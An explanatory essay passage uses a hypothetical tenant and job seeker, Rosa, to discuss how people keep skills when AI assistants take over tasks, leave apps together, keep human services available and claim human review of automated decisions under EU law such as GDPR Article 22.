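The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors there still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, which is more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. If their skill really fell, that practice didn't prevent it. Unaided practice may also harm patients if the doctor misses something the software would have spotted. Rosa can experiment with less risk by writing every fourth application herself and checking whether it takes longer each time.

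An assistant could also give hints before answers. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed to guide them reduced the harm. This is stronger evidence than the results for hint users in Liu and colleagues' own trial, because students were assigned to a version at random. Liu and colleagues still expect such features to help only a little, because the complete answer is always a tempting alternative. If a tutor won't finish Rosa's bookkeeping exercise, she can ask another assistant.

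### Leaving with other people

If Rosa could take her data with her when she changed assistants, she wouldn't have to rebuild her list of past employers or rewrite the letters that worked. But her neighbours would still be using the tenants' app. To leave it without missing its news, she would need the app and her new service to exchange messages, as telephone networks do. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a bill to require this of online communication services was introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, and that earlier versions failed.

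Groups can also agree to leave an app together. Rosa's tenants' group could decide at one meeting to put every notice in the lobby for a month, and then vote on whether to continue. A month is short enough for doubters to accept, and it would let them compare life with and without the app. Schools have done something similar by rule. By early 2026, 34 US states and Washington, DC, prohibited or restricted mobile phones in schools, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. A pupil who keeps her phone in her bag misses less when her classmates have to do the same. Adults would have more reason to object to such a rule, especially if they use an app for work.

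### Keeping people available

Keeping a service going is cheaper than bringing it back. If Rosa's landlord opened the office for only two afternoons a week, it would keep the room and some trained staff, and returning to full hours later would cost less than $24,000. In 2023, rail companies proposed closing most station ticket offices in England. The consultation drew hundreds of thousands of responses, mostly objections, and the government asked the companies to drop the plans. The offices were still open, so nobody had to pay to rebuild them.

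After a closure, a service can reopen with fewer users if they commit to it for longer. If Rosa's landlord recovered the $24,000 over four years instead of one, it would need only an extra $500 a month. The office would then need 35 users, and 40 tenants want it back. They would have to convince the landlord that they would keep using it for four years, perhaps by paying something in advance, as Kahn suggested for the railway.

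Some companies reverse course by themselves. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that cost-cutting had gone too far and lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It planned to use remote workers, so it didn't need to reopen any offices. It could also see the problem in its own results. Rosa's landlord might not see one if tenants who are unhappy with the chat line stay because they have nowhere cheaper to move.

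### Asking for a human decision in the EU

A legal right to human review applies whether or not a company wants to offer it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may still make them in a few cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

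Article 22 of the GDPR probably covers a job application that software rejects before anyone reads it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A similar argument could apply to a vendor whose scores lead employers to reject Rosa. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. Article 22 is less likely to help with her rent, because software can price a flat without knowing anything about the tenant.

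The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but most of the duties on those systems are not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed these duties for AI used in areas including employment, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Until then, Rosa would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

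The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on amending it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the proposals were heading into negotiations between the EU institutions. Netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the European Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used one of these, the right to see the data a company holds on them, to defend their rights at work.

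Human review could greatly help someone whom a shared model rejects everywhere. Suppose Rosa asks all ten employers for a review, and each reviewer judges her independently and has a 20% chance of overturning the rejection. Her chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the reviewers mostly defer to the software and overturn only 2% of rejections, her chance falls to about 18%. A law that requires a person to look at each case therefore achieves little unless that person has the time, information and authority to disagree.

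Rosa would also have to know that software had rejected her, and then make ten requests. If the library takes a month to review her application and fills the post in the meantime, she may learn that the rejection was a mistake and still not get an interview.
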